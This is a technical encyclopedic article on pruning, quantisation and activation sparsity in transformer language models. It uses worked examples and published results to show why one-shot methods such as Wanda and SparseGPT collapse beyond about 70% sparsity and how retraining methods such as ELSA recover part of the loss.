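# Limits of pruning and sparsification in transformer language models

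## Sparsity, pruning and quantisation in a transformer

Pruning, quantisation and activation sparsity are three ways to reduce the storage or computation a trained neural network needs. Pruning sets some of the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to zero. Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits. Activation sparsity leaves the weights unchanged and skips internal values that are zero or close to zero for a given input. Engineers use all three to fit large language models into less memory. They also interest researchers who want to understand these models. If a network still works after losing most of its weights, what remains might be simple enough to understand, and the point at which a network fails as weights are removed is evidence about how its parts depend on one another.

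Sparsity here means the share of values that are exactly zero, so a matrix at 70% sparsity keeps 30% of its entries. A dense model has almost no zero weights.

### Where the weights are

Nearly all large language models are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token separately. A last step turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

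The residual stream is the vector that runs through the stack for each token. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as the sum of the token's original vector and everything that the earlier blocks have added. They also point out that the stream has no privileged basis, so the model behaves the same if the stream is rotated and every matrix that touches it is rotated to match. But that rotation would turn most sparse matrices into dense ones. A count of zeros therefore depends on the coordinate system, and a matrix with no zeros could still have a simple structure in a different one.

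An attention block has four weight matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The block compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens up to and including it, and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the average back into the residual stream. The block does this several times in parallel, each time with a separate slice of the matrices, called a head. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads' outputs add up, so deleting a head removes one term from the sum and leaves the other heads in that block unchanged.

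The MLP of the original transformer had two matrices. The first widened the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, a function named ReLU set the negative ones to zero, and the second matrix brought the result back to 512. Each of the 2,048 values in the middle is a neuron. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried versions with three matrices, among them SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\,[\,\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\,]$$

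The sign $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $\mathrm{Swish}(z)$ is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$. Shazeer found that SwiGLU gave lower loss at equal size but offered no explanation. By 2024 it was the most widely used variant in recent language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). Switching from ReLU to Swish reduces activation sparsity, because ReLU produces many exact zeros and Swish almost none.

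These parts are very unequal in size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the dimensions of Meta's open Llama 3 models, and for the 8-billion-parameter version they give the following counts (arithmetic):

| Matrices in one layer | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output | 2 × (4,096 × 4,096) | 33.6 million |
| Key and value | 2 × (4,096 × 1,024) | 8.4 million |
| Gate, up and down (MLP) | 3 × (4,096 × 14,336) | 176.2 million |

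The MLP holds 81% of the weights in a Llama 3 layer. In Qwen 3 8B, whose dimensions appear in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), it holds 78%. Setting half the weights in a Llama 3 layer to zero therefore requires at least three fifths of those zeros to be in the MLP, even if all the attention weights are removed.

### One matrix, three operations

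Take a matrix with two rows and four columns, and an input vector to multiply it by:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&-0.5&0.4&0.1\\-0.2&0.7&0.1&-0.3\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\\0.1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The product $Wx$ is (1.94, −0.69). Pruning $W$ to 50% sparsity by size keeps the four weights with the largest absolute values (0.9, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.7) and sets the others to zero for every input. A mask, a matrix of zeros and ones with the same shape as $W$, records which weights are kept.

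Activation sparsity works on $x$ instead. The second entry of $x$ is zero, so the computer can skip the second column of $W$ and get exactly the same answer. If it also treats the 0.1 as zero, it can skip the third column, but this introduces a small error. All eight weights stay in memory because the computer may need the skipped columns for the next token.

*The Unseen Frontier* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) gives a common rule for quantisation: divide every weight by a scale $s=\max|w|/v_{\max}$, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest number the format can hold, and round to the nearest integer. With three bits per weight and $v_{\max}=3$, the scale is 0.3 and the stored integers are (3, −2, 1, 0) and (−1, 2, 0, −1). Multiplying them by 0.3 recovers approximate weights. Two of the eight weights have become zero, so coarse rounding also prunes slightly.

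| Operation | Output for this $x$ | Storage, starting from 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.94, −0.69) | 128 bits |
| Unstructured pruning, 50% | (1.84, 0) | 64 bits plus an 8-bit mask |
| 2:4 pruning, 50% | (1.80, −0.30) | 64 bits plus positions |
| Skipping columns 2 and 3 | (1.90, −0.70) | 128 bits |
| Rounding to 3 bits | (1.83, −0.90) | 24 bits plus the scale |

Pruning by size reduced the second output to zero, although it removed only the smallest weights. The large weight it kept in that row, 0.7, was multiplied by an input of zero, while the weights it removed, −0.2 and −0.3, would have been multiplied by the two largest inputs. One vector can't show which method is best, but it shows why most recent methods run calibration data, a small sample of text, through the model before choosing what to remove.

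The table shows two kinds of pruning, unstructured and 2:4. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in a matrix. The 2:4 pattern allows at most two non-zero weights in every group of four, which some GPUs can use to compute faster. In the example, it removes the 0.4 in the first row but keeps the smaller −0.3 in the second. Structured pruning removes whole attention heads, neurons or layers, leaving smaller matrices that any hardware can multiply quickly. Removing larger units also removes more useful weights along with the useless ones. In Llama 3 8B, one MLP neuron works out to 12,288 weights (a row of the gate matrix, a row of the up matrix and a column of the down matrix), and one query head with its share of the output matrix works out to about a million.

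### Loss and perplexity

Most pruning papers report damage as a rise in perplexity. A language model gives each token in a test text some probability $p$, and its loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over the $N$ tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),\qquad \mathrm{PPL}=e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In Shazeer's experiments, which scored the model on filling gaps in text, the ReLU network had a loss of 1.677 and the SwiGLU network 1.636, or perplexities of about 5.35 and 5.13. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so equal ratios of perplexity mean equal differences in loss. Going from 5 to 10 raises the loss by 0.69 per token, as does going from 50 to 100. Perplexities are comparable only when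 measured on the same test text, split into tokens in the same way.

### Early pruning

The idea that a trained network carries far more weights than it needs is older than the transformer by almost three decades. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined the saliency of a weight as the change in the network's error when someone deletes it. Measuring that directly, one weight at a time, would have taken too long, so they approximated the error around the trained solution by a quadratic. At a minimum the slope is zero and only the curvature is left. Ignoring interactions between weights, the saliency of weight $u_k$ becomes

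$$s_k=\tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2$$

where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. A small weight can have a high saliency if the error curves steeply along it. Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network of 2,578 free parameters that read handwritten postcode digits. The formula predicted the rise in error well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the total. After that the neglected interactions began to count. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the parameters and keep performance almost the same.

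In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which accounts for interactions between weights. It deletes a weight and then adjusts all the others to compensate, using the full matrix of second derivatives. The interaction terms were large in every problem they studied. On a nine-weight network trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), both deletion by size and Optimal Brain Damage removed an essential weight, and retraining could not repair the network. On three small logic problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut the weights by 62% to 90% at equal accuracy. Hassibi and Stork noted that one could recover the logical rules behind the data from networks this small, and suggested that pruning might answer the complaint that neural networks are unintelligible. That hope persists, though the paper's finding about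 interactions counts against it, since a weight whose importance depends on the others is hard to explain alone.

Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) brought pruning to large image classifiers in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. They returned to the simplest rule, deleting every weight below a threshold, then retrained the remaining weights and repeated the cycle. This cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy, and the larger VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million. Most of AlexNet's reduction came from two oversized fully connected layers, which held about nine tenths of its weights and were cut to 9% of their size. The convolutional layers after the first kept more than a third of their weights. Retraining AlexNet took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours for the original training. Without retraining, only about half the connections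 could be removed before accuracy fell.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

If a tenth of the weights is enough, why train the rest? Earlier attempts to train pruned architectures from scratch had mostly given worse results than pruning a trained network. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the starting values made the difference. Their procedure runs as follows:

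1. Initialise a network with random weights $\theta_0$ and train it.
2. Prune the smallest trained weights, which gives a mask $m$.
3. Rewind the surviving weights to the values they had in $\theta_0$.
4. Train this smaller network with the mask fixed.

Repeating the cycle and removing a modest share of the remaining weights each time, often 20%, worked better than one large cut.

Suppose the full network reaches its lowest validation loss at iteration $j$ with test accuracy $a$, and the masked network, starting from $m\odot\theta_0$, reaches its own lowest loss at iteration $j'$ with test accuracy $a'$. Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis is that for a dense, randomly initialised network there is some mask $m$ such that $j'\le j$, $a'\ge a$ and the masked network has far fewer weights than the original. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

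On Lenet, a network of 266,000 weights for handwritten digits, tickets at 78.9% sparsity reached their lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Training speed and accuracy did not fall back to the full network's level until 96.4% sparsity. Frankle and Carbin use "sparsity" for the share of weights kept, so their 21.1% is 78.9% here. Three small convolutional networks for CIFAR10, a set of tiny colour photographs, stayed above their original accuracy until about 98% of their weights were gone. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random starting values. The Lenet tickets then began to lose accuracy at 78.9% sparsity instead of 97.1%.

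Winning tickets were harder to find in deeper networks. At VGG-19's usual learning rate, Frankle and Carbin found them only when they raised the rate gradually at the start of training, and these tickets were up to 98.5% sparse. In Resnet-18 they found none at the usual rate under any setting they tried, but at a lower rate they found tickets up to 88.2% sparse. VGG-19 did not always need its original starting values. With up to 80% of its weights removed and the rest reset to new random values, it could still be trained to match the full network.

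A winning ticket still needs training, and its weights move further in training than the others do. Finding one also took a lot of computation, because Frankle and Carbin got the mask by training the full network, 15 or more times in a row for the smallest tickets. They compared tickets with full networks on accuracy and training time, which doesn't show whether the two compute their answers in the same way or whether a ticket is any easier to understand. They also suggested that ordinary training works by seeking out a well-initialised subnetwork, but labelled this an untested conjecture. All their evidence came from small image datasets. Some later accounts go beyond these limits. In *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the subnetwork as highly sparse and able to outperform the original, and say many works have proved the hypothesis, though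 they list scalability among the open issues.

Most methods have fallen well short of removing nine tenths of a language model's weights, although the earlier results gave researchers reason to expect this of language models, which are thousands of times larger. Lee and colleagues report that pruning usually stalls at 50–60% in language models, compared with the 90% or more that was common in earlier networks. SparseGPT, a one-shot method (it prunes a trained model in a single pass, without retraining), raised the perplexity of the small language model OPT-125M from 49.83 at 60% sparsity to over 1,000 at 80%, an increase in loss of at least 3 per token. Some of the gap between language models and earlier networks comes from comparing different procedures, because the 90% figures all include retraining. Without retraining, Han and colleagues could remove half of AlexNet's connections, which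 is close to the limit for one-shot pruning of language models.

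## Removing weights after training without retraining

The standard one-shot pruning methods for language models are magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. Each scores every weight by the damage its removal would do and deletes those with the lowest scores. Wanda and SparseGPT still leave a usable model after removing half the weights. At 70% sparsity the damage is severe, and at 90% the models are no longer useful for predicting text.

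### Estimating the damage

Pruning changes a model's weights $w$ by some vector $\delta$. A second-order Taylor expansion estimates what this does to the loss $L$:

$$\Delta L\approx g^{T}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{T}H\delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the trained weights and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. After training, $g$ is close to zero, which leaves the second term. Removing only weight $q$ means $\delta_q=-w_q$ and every other entry of $\delta$ is zero, so the estimate becomes $\tfrac12H_{qq}w_q^2$. Le Cun and colleagues used this quantity as the weight's saliency in Optimal Brain Damage.

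The other weights could also move to make up for the loss. The best adjustment minimises $\tfrac12\delta^{T}H\delta$ subject to $\delta_q=-w_q$. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that condition gives $\delta=-\lambda H^{-1}e_q$, where $e_q$ has a one in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere, and the condition then fixes $\lambda=w_q/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$. The result is Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon:

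$$\delta=-\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q,\qquad \Delta L\approx\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

This cost is never higher than the saliency, because leaving the other weights alone is one of the permitted adjustments.

For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to compute. Pruning methods for language models therefore swap the loss for an easier target, the output of one weight matrix at a time. They run calibration data through the model, collect the inputs $X$ that reach a matrix $W$, and look for a mask $M$ and adjusted weights $\hat W$ that minimise

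$$\|WX-(M\odot\hat W)X\|^2$$

For each row of a layer's weight matrix $W$, the squared error that pruning causes in the output is exactly $\delta^{T}H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the row's weights, $X$ holds the layer's calibration inputs, and $H=XX^{T}$ is the same for every row. The diagonal of $H$ holds the squared norm of each input over the calibration tokens, and the other entries measure how much two inputs vary together. Choosing the best mask and weights jointly is still NP-hard (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023, *SparseGPT*), so every practical method approximates the solution.

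### Magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT

Take one row with two weights, 0.5 and 0.1. Over the calibration data their inputs have norms of 1 and 10 and a correlation of 0.8, so

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&8\\8&100\end{pmatrix}$$

Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight, 0.1, even though it multiplies the large input, so the squared output error is $0.1^2\times100=1.0$. The rule needs no calibration data and would work well if all inputs were about the same size, but in large language models they are not. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work which found that, in models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest. In Frantar and Alistarh's test on OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model, magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity, and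 accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

Wanda, the method that Sun and colleagues proposed, multiplies each weight's size by the norm of its input:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$$

The scores in the example are 0.5 and 1.0, so Wanda deletes the first weight, which gives an error of 0.25. Squaring the score gives $H_{jj}W_{ij}^2$, which is the Optimal Brain Damage saliency with a layer's output in place of the loss. Wanda works from the first layer to the last. It records the norms of a layer's inputs, deletes the lowest-scoring share of each row, and recomputes the activations with the pruned layer before moving on. Sun and colleagues found that comparing weights only within each row worked better than comparing them across the whole matrix, although it allows fewer masks. Comparing within rows also worked better for magnitude scores in language models, but not in image classifiers.

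SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights, which Wanda leaves unchanged. The two inputs in the example tend to rise and fall together, so changing the second weight can partly compensate for deleting the first. Raising the second weight by 0.04 after the deletion gives an error of $0.25-8(0.04)+100(0.04)^2=0.09$.

| Deleted weight | Surviving weight | Squared output error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (magnitude) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
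| 0.1, best possible repair | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 (Wanda) | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, best possible repair (SparseGPT) | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The repair removes 64% of the error in both cases, which is the square of the correlation. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the repair would remove none of the error, and the error from removing a weight would depend only on that weight and its input.

For a whole matrix the exact repair is expensive. Each row has its own mask and so needs its own matrix inverse, and the total cost grows with the fourth power of the model's width. Frantar and Alistarh brought this down to the third power by working through the columns in a fixed order:

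1. Compute $H$ from the calibration inputs, then the series of inverses that remain as the columns drop out one by one from the left.
2. Take the next 128 columns, score each weight by $w_q^2/[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ and mark the lowest scorers.
3. Go through these columns from left to right. Set each marked weight to zero and adjust the weights to its right in the same row.
4. Move on to the next 128 columns and score them with their updated values.

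All the rows can share the same inverses, and pruning OPT-175B took under four and a half hours on a single GPU. The drawback is that SparseGPT can compensate for a removed weight only by adjusting weights in columns to its right. In the example, it could not have cut the error from 1.0 to 0.36, because the weight that would have to change is on the left. *ROSE* (2026) reorders the columns so that those with the largest expected errors are pruned first, while most of the row can still be adjusted. This gave a lower output error than SparseGPT at every sparsity tested, with the largest gains at high sparsity. Reversing the order gave a higher error.

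### Results from 50% to 95% sparsity

The original papers focused on sparsities around 50%. Frantar and Alistarh removed 50–60% of OPT-175B's weights with little rise in perplexity. Sun and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B on seven zero-shot tasks. At 50% sparsity, its mean accuracy fell from 59.71% to 56.24% with either Wanda or SparseGPT, and to 51.14% with magnitude pruning. The 70-billion-parameter version fell only from 67.08% to 67.03% with Wanda. Both papers report that larger models lose less at the same sparsity.

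Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the three methods at much higher sparsities in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, as baselines for a method that retrains the model. The table gives the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B after pruning with each method, measured on WikiText-2, a test set of Wikipedia articles. The 50% row comes from *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's set-up, the dense model has a perplexity of 5.12 instead of 5.47.

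| Sparsity | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| 50% (dense 5.12) | 14.90 | 6.41 | – |
| 70% | about 44,000 | 69.91 | 26.02 |
| 90% | no valid number | 9,313 | 1,514 |
| 95% | about 170,000 | about 14,000 | 5,619 |

SparseGPT raises loss by 1.6 per token at 70% sparsity and by 5.6 at 90%. Newer models show the same pattern. For Qwen-3-8B-Base, SparseGPT raises perplexity from 6.93 in the dense model to 20.43 at 70% sparsity and 369 at 90%.

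SparseGPT accounts for correlations between inputs, which Wanda ignores. At 50% sparsity the two had equal accuracy on LLaMA-2-7B, but at 70% Wanda's loss was higher by about 1.0 per token. This suggests that scoring weights one at a time is good enough for removing the first half. Beyond that, the increase in loss from removing a weight depends heavily on which other weights remain to compensate. Hassibi and Stork met the same difficulty in networks with a handful of weights.

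Sun and colleagues concluded from the results at 50% sparsity that language models must contain effective sparse subnetworks exactly at their trained weights, not just close to them, because Wanda does not change the weights it keeps. The results support this at moderate sparsity. But a subnetwork with half of a model's 7 billion weights is hardly easier to understand than the full model, and the subnetworks Wanda leaves at 90% sparsity do not work.

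### Why the damage grows so fast

Lee and colleagues blame the layerwise target for three reasons. First, no solver fits a pruned layer perfectly, and the small errors left in each layer can compound into a large one. Second, the method optimises each layer separately to match the dense model's activations, even though the best sparse model might use different ones. Third, the target differs from the language-modelling loss, so even a perfect fit on the calibration text would guarantee little about predicting new text.

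The compounding can be written down. Suppose pruning layer $\ell$ adds a new error $r_\ell$ to its output, and let $J_\ell$ be the matrix that describes how the layer passes on small errors in its input. The error at the end of an $L$-layer model is then approximately

$$e_L\approx\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}J_L J_{L-1}\cdots J_{\ell+1}\,r_\ell$$

An error in an early layer passes through many later layers, each of which can enlarge it or shrink it.

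In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) pruned LLaMA-3-8B to 2:4 sparsity with Wanda, which raised its perplexity from 5.83 to 21.85. They then tuned the surviving weights to match the dense model's activations. Tuning one matrix at a time lowered perplexity only to 19.2, while tuning each attention block and each MLP as a unit lowered it to 10.7.

Wagner and colleagues measured two errors to find out why. On the dense model's inputs, matrices fitted one at a time reproduced their original outputs about as well as matrices fitted in larger pieces. But when the pruned model ran on its own activations, its accumulated error was much larger, so the damage came from combining the individual fits. They also split each layer into three arbitrary groups that mixed attention and MLP matrices. This still reached 12.1, and they concluded that a piece has to include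 a nonlinear step, whatever else it contains. Fitting several matrices and a nonlinearity together can let one matrix correct the errors of another.

Their results give less support to Lee and colleagues' second reason. Fitting a quarter of the model at once, rather than half a layer, left perplexity about the same or slightly worse (10.53 against 10.24 on LLaMA-3-8B at 2:4 sparsity), so joint optimisation over long stretches of the model did not help at this sparsity. The penalty for fitting single matrices was also smaller in the larger model. For Qwen-2.5 at 2:4 sparsity, single-matrix fitting gave a perplexity of 13.89 at 32 billion parameters, against 6.50 for whole layers, but 5.96 against 5.86 at 72 billion.

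The third reason, the substitute target, does little harm at 50% sparsity. Matching activations brought LLaMA-3-8B to a perplexity of 7.68, while fine-tuning on next-token prediction reached 7.70 with 64 times as many text samples. At 90% the substitute target seems to do more harm, since methods that train the pruned model on the language-modelling loss do far better than any layerwise method. But those methods also use far more text. Lee and colleagues' training run used 67 million tokens, while a common calibration set of 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens has about 262,000. It is therefore unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement comes from the target and how much from the extra data.

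### Do errors always grow with depth?

Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, studied how later layers change an error introduced in an earlier one. They added random noise to the output of one layer of LLaMA-2-7B, at 1% of that output's magnitude, which they give as the scale of the error from actual pruning. They then tracked the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed activations, relative to the size of the activations. This relative difference mostly grew when the noise was added in early layers and mostly shrank when it was added in middle or late layers. With noise of 0.01%, it grew from every starting layer they showed.

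According to Jing and colleagues, total error in a pruned model rises with depth because every layer adds some, even though each error shrinks as it passes through later layers. They attribute this shrinking to nonlinear steps such as normalisation and softmax, which bring a disturbed activation closer to the value it would have without pruning.

More ordinary effects could also explain the measurement. Activations in the residual stream get larger with depth, so an error of constant size would also shrink relative to them. Rounding may cause part of the growth at 0.01% noise. Jing and colleagues used 16-bit arithmetic, in which a single rounding can shift a number by up to about 0.05%, five times the size of the smaller noise. They argue that the smooth transition between the two behaviours rules out numerical artefacts, but the influence of rounding would also fade smoothly as the noise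 grew.

### Uneven sparsity, better solvers and rescaling

If errors in early layers do the most harm, giving every layer the same sparsity is wasteful. Wanda and SparseGPT usually do this because their scores measure error in each layer's own output, and those errors aren't on a common scale. Several later methods set each layer's sparsity separately. OWL removes fewer weights from layers with many outlying activations. ATP increases sparsity in equal steps from the first layer to the last, based on a proof that pruning more of an early layer raises the minimum error of every layer after it. Jing and colleagues compared these methods on LLaMA-2-7B at 70% overall sparsity (the unpruned model's perplexity is 5.12) and added a correction to OWL that moves sparsity towards the layers whose errors shrink.

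| Allocation across layers | With Wanda | With SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 72.90 | 23.69 |
| OWL | 30.55 | 19.72 |
| OWL with the correction | 23.19 | 18.27 |
| ATP | 22.00 | 18.28 |

Wanda improves greatly, closing most of its gap to SparseGPT, which improves much less. Even the best result has a loss 1.3 per token higher than the dense model's. Jing and colleagues chose the strength of their correction by its perplexity on WikiText-2, the same data they report results on, so its advantage is probably somewhat inflated. But a random correction tuned in the same way made OWL with Wanda worse (36.72), so their measure of absorption seems to help identify which layers can spare weights.

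Other methods keep the layerwise target but solve it more accurately. *OPTIMA* (2025) takes a finished mask and finds the optimal values for the surviving weights, which raised average accuracy by up to 3.97 percentage points on LLaMA and Gemma models. ALPS, another improved solver, is the strongest layerwise method in a comparison that Jang and colleagues took from Lee and colleagues. On LLaMA-2-7B, it reached a perplexity of 19.39 at 70% sparsity and 248.8 at 90%, where SparseGPT reached 1,514. Even so, ALPS's loss at 90% is 3.8 nats per token higher than the dense model's. The size of this remaining gap suggests that inexact fitting is not the main obstacle.

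Yu and colleagues tried a method that takes less computation. Deleting weights weakens the signal that a matrix passes on, so after pruning they rescale the remaining weights to restore the original spread of each row and column. They also adjust Wanda's score so that a few very active inputs dominate it less. On LLaMA-2-7B at 50% sparsity, the two changes together lowered perplexity from 6.41 to 6.19. On Qwen2.5-7B at 2:4 sparsity, rescaling alone lowered Wanda's perplexity from 61.50 to 9.90. But on LLaMA-3-70B at 2:4 sparsity, rescaling alone raised it from 9.39 to 54.02, and the two changes together gave 12.00, still worse than plain Wanda. None of these tests goes above 50% sparsity, which is also the level of the 2:4 pattern, so they provide little evidence about the collapse beyond 70%.

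*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) reports a related correction, which an AI research agent found while debugging a faulty pruning mask. The correction restores the balance of activations across rows and columns. It lowered perplexity by 18–50% on models with 125 million to 9 billion parameters, equivalent to a reduction of 0.2 to 0.7 in loss per token.

Once the surviving weights can adjust properly, the choice of which weights to delete matters much less. In Wagner and colleagues' tests, pruning Qwen-2.5-7B to 2:4 sparsity gave a perplexity of 5,975 with magnitude pruning, 15.98 with Wanda and 13.02 with SparseGPT. After they tuned each layer to match its original activations, the perplexities were 10.18, 9.60 and 9.69 respectively. In the worked example, repair similarly reduced the error of the worst choice from 1.0 to 0.36. Even weights that look essential by their saliency scores can be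 replaced at this sparsity if other weights can change, so a high score is weak evidence that a particular weight has a function of its own.

### What perplexity misses

Pruning can seriously damage a model's abilities even when perplexity rises only slightly. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of deleting whole layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Without eight of its attention layers, the model averaged 69.8% on five question-answering tasks with fixed options, slightly above its original 69.3%. On five tasks where it had to write out an answer or a program, its average fell from 22.3 to 13.2. Deleting eight MLP layers instead reduced the averages to 64.3% on the fixed-option tasks and 0.8 on the writing tasks. When He and colleagues pruned individual weights with Wanda, increasing sparsity also hurt performance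 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, much more than on HellaSwag, where the model only picks the best ending for a passage.

One possible explanation for why pruning harms text generation more than multiple-choice answering comes from tracing the error through the model's last steps. Pruning a layer changes the direction of the internal activations only a little, and the same is true of the logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. The softmax that turns logits into probabilities can amplify the remaining differences. Picking one of four options depends only on the order of four scores, while generating text uses the full distribution hundreds of times, and each sampled token becomes part of the next input.

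Perplexity is calculated from probabilities after the softmax, so it reflects the softmax's amplification of pruning errors. It doesn't reflect how a wrong token affects later ones during generation, because when perplexity is measured, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text rather than its own output. Suppose a solution takes 300 tokens and any wrong token ruins it. If pruning lowers the chance of the right token from 99.9% to 99.5%, the loss rises by only 0.004 per token, but the chance of a correct solution drops from 74% to 22%. Real models can sometimes recover from an error, so the actual effect should be milder.

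In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) found accuracy losses at sparsities where perplexity normally rises little. They pruned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Wanda and had it answer ARC-Challenge science questions with step-by-step reasoning. It answered 68.7% correctly at 10% sparsity and 43.9% at 20%. Over the same range, its score on GSM8K rose from 59.5% to 72.1%. More pruning is unlikely to have improved its arithmetic by that much, so these scores are noisy, and the fall on ARC-Challenge may be exaggerated too.

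Sheth and colleagues also tried a different score. They switched off each attention head in turn, measured the rise in loss on reasoning problems, and protected the weights of the heads that mattered most. At 20% sparsity this method reached 70.8% on ARC-Challenge, though it did worse than Wanda on GSM8K (65.4%). If the ARC-Challenge result holds up, the model can do this task without a fifth of its weights, but Wanda removed some that it needed.

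Multiple-choice accuracy can also mislead. Jing and colleagues used seven tasks, three with two possible answers and four with four, so guessing would score about 36% on average. LLaMA-2-7B scored 33.43% after Wanda pruned it to 70% sparsity, which is no better than guessing. In Jang and colleagues' comparison at 90% sparsity, four pruning methods all scored about 32%, although their perplexities ranged from 249 to 16,000. Accuracy and perplexity sometimes rank models differently. On Qwen3-8B at 70% sparsity, adding OWL to Wanda improved perplexity from 82.53 to 66.40 but reduced accuracy from 43.03% to 38.82%.

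Part of the problem may be the calibration data. Wanda and SparseGPT usually measure activations on 128 passages from C4, a collection of general web text, so weights that matter mainly for long chains of reasoning may get low scores. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) keeps both pruning methods but builds calibration sets for reasoning models and rescales the recorded activations to protect the weights most important for correct reasoning.

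## Retraining a pruned model, and the comparison with a smaller dense model

Pruning LLaMA-2-7B to 90% sparsity with SparseGPT results in a perplexity of 1,514. Retraining the surviving weights lowers that to 13.41, so most of the damage is repairable, and deleting the weights gradually during training gives 11.60. Even the gradually pruned model predicts text less well than the dense one and has lost most of its ability to solve maths problems. An alternative to the pruned model is a small dense model with the same number of weights, which is simpler to run.

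### ELSA

Lee and colleagues drop the layerwise target and minimise the language-modelling loss $f$ itself, subject to a limit on the number of non-zero weights:

$$\min_x f(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x\|_0\le k$$

Gradient descent can't enforce this limit, because a count of non-zeros has no useful slope to follow. Their method, ELSA, uses a technique called ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), which keeps two copies of the weights. One copy, $x$, is dense and learns from text. The other, $z$, never has more than $k$ non-zeros. A third vector, $u$, accumulates the difference between them. Each round has three steps:

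1. Train $x$ on next-token prediction, with an added penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|x-z+u\|^2$ that pulls it towards $z$.
2. Set $z$ to $x+u$, keeping $k$ entries and setting the others to zero.
3. Add $x-z$ to $u$.

Suppose there are two weights, the loss is $\tfrac12(x_1-1)^2+\tfrac12(x_2-0.8)^2$, and only one weight can be kept. Starting from $z=(1,0)$ and $u=(0,0)$ with $\lambda=1$, the first weight stays at 1 while the second goes to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1. The second entry of $u$ grows from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.7. It approaches 0.8, the value that exactly cancels the gradient of the loss at zero, so the second weight converges to zero. In a real network the weights interact, so the others can adapt while the ones being pruned shrink.

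Plain ADMM keeps the largest entries in step 2. ELSA keeps those with the largest $\hat F_{ii}(x_i+u_i)^2$, where $\hat F_{ii}$ is the average squared gradient for weight $i$, an estimate of the loss's curvature. Adam, the optimiser that trains $x$, already tracks this average, so computing the score adds almost no overhead. Using this score lowered the perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-3B from 29.44 to 28.24 at 70% sparsity, and from 65.41 to 48.69 at 90%.

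Lee and colleagues also prove that, if the loss is smooth and the penalty is strong enough, a small gradient step followed by re-pruning can't improve any point the method converges to. This guarantee is local, so a much better sparse model could still exist elsewhere.

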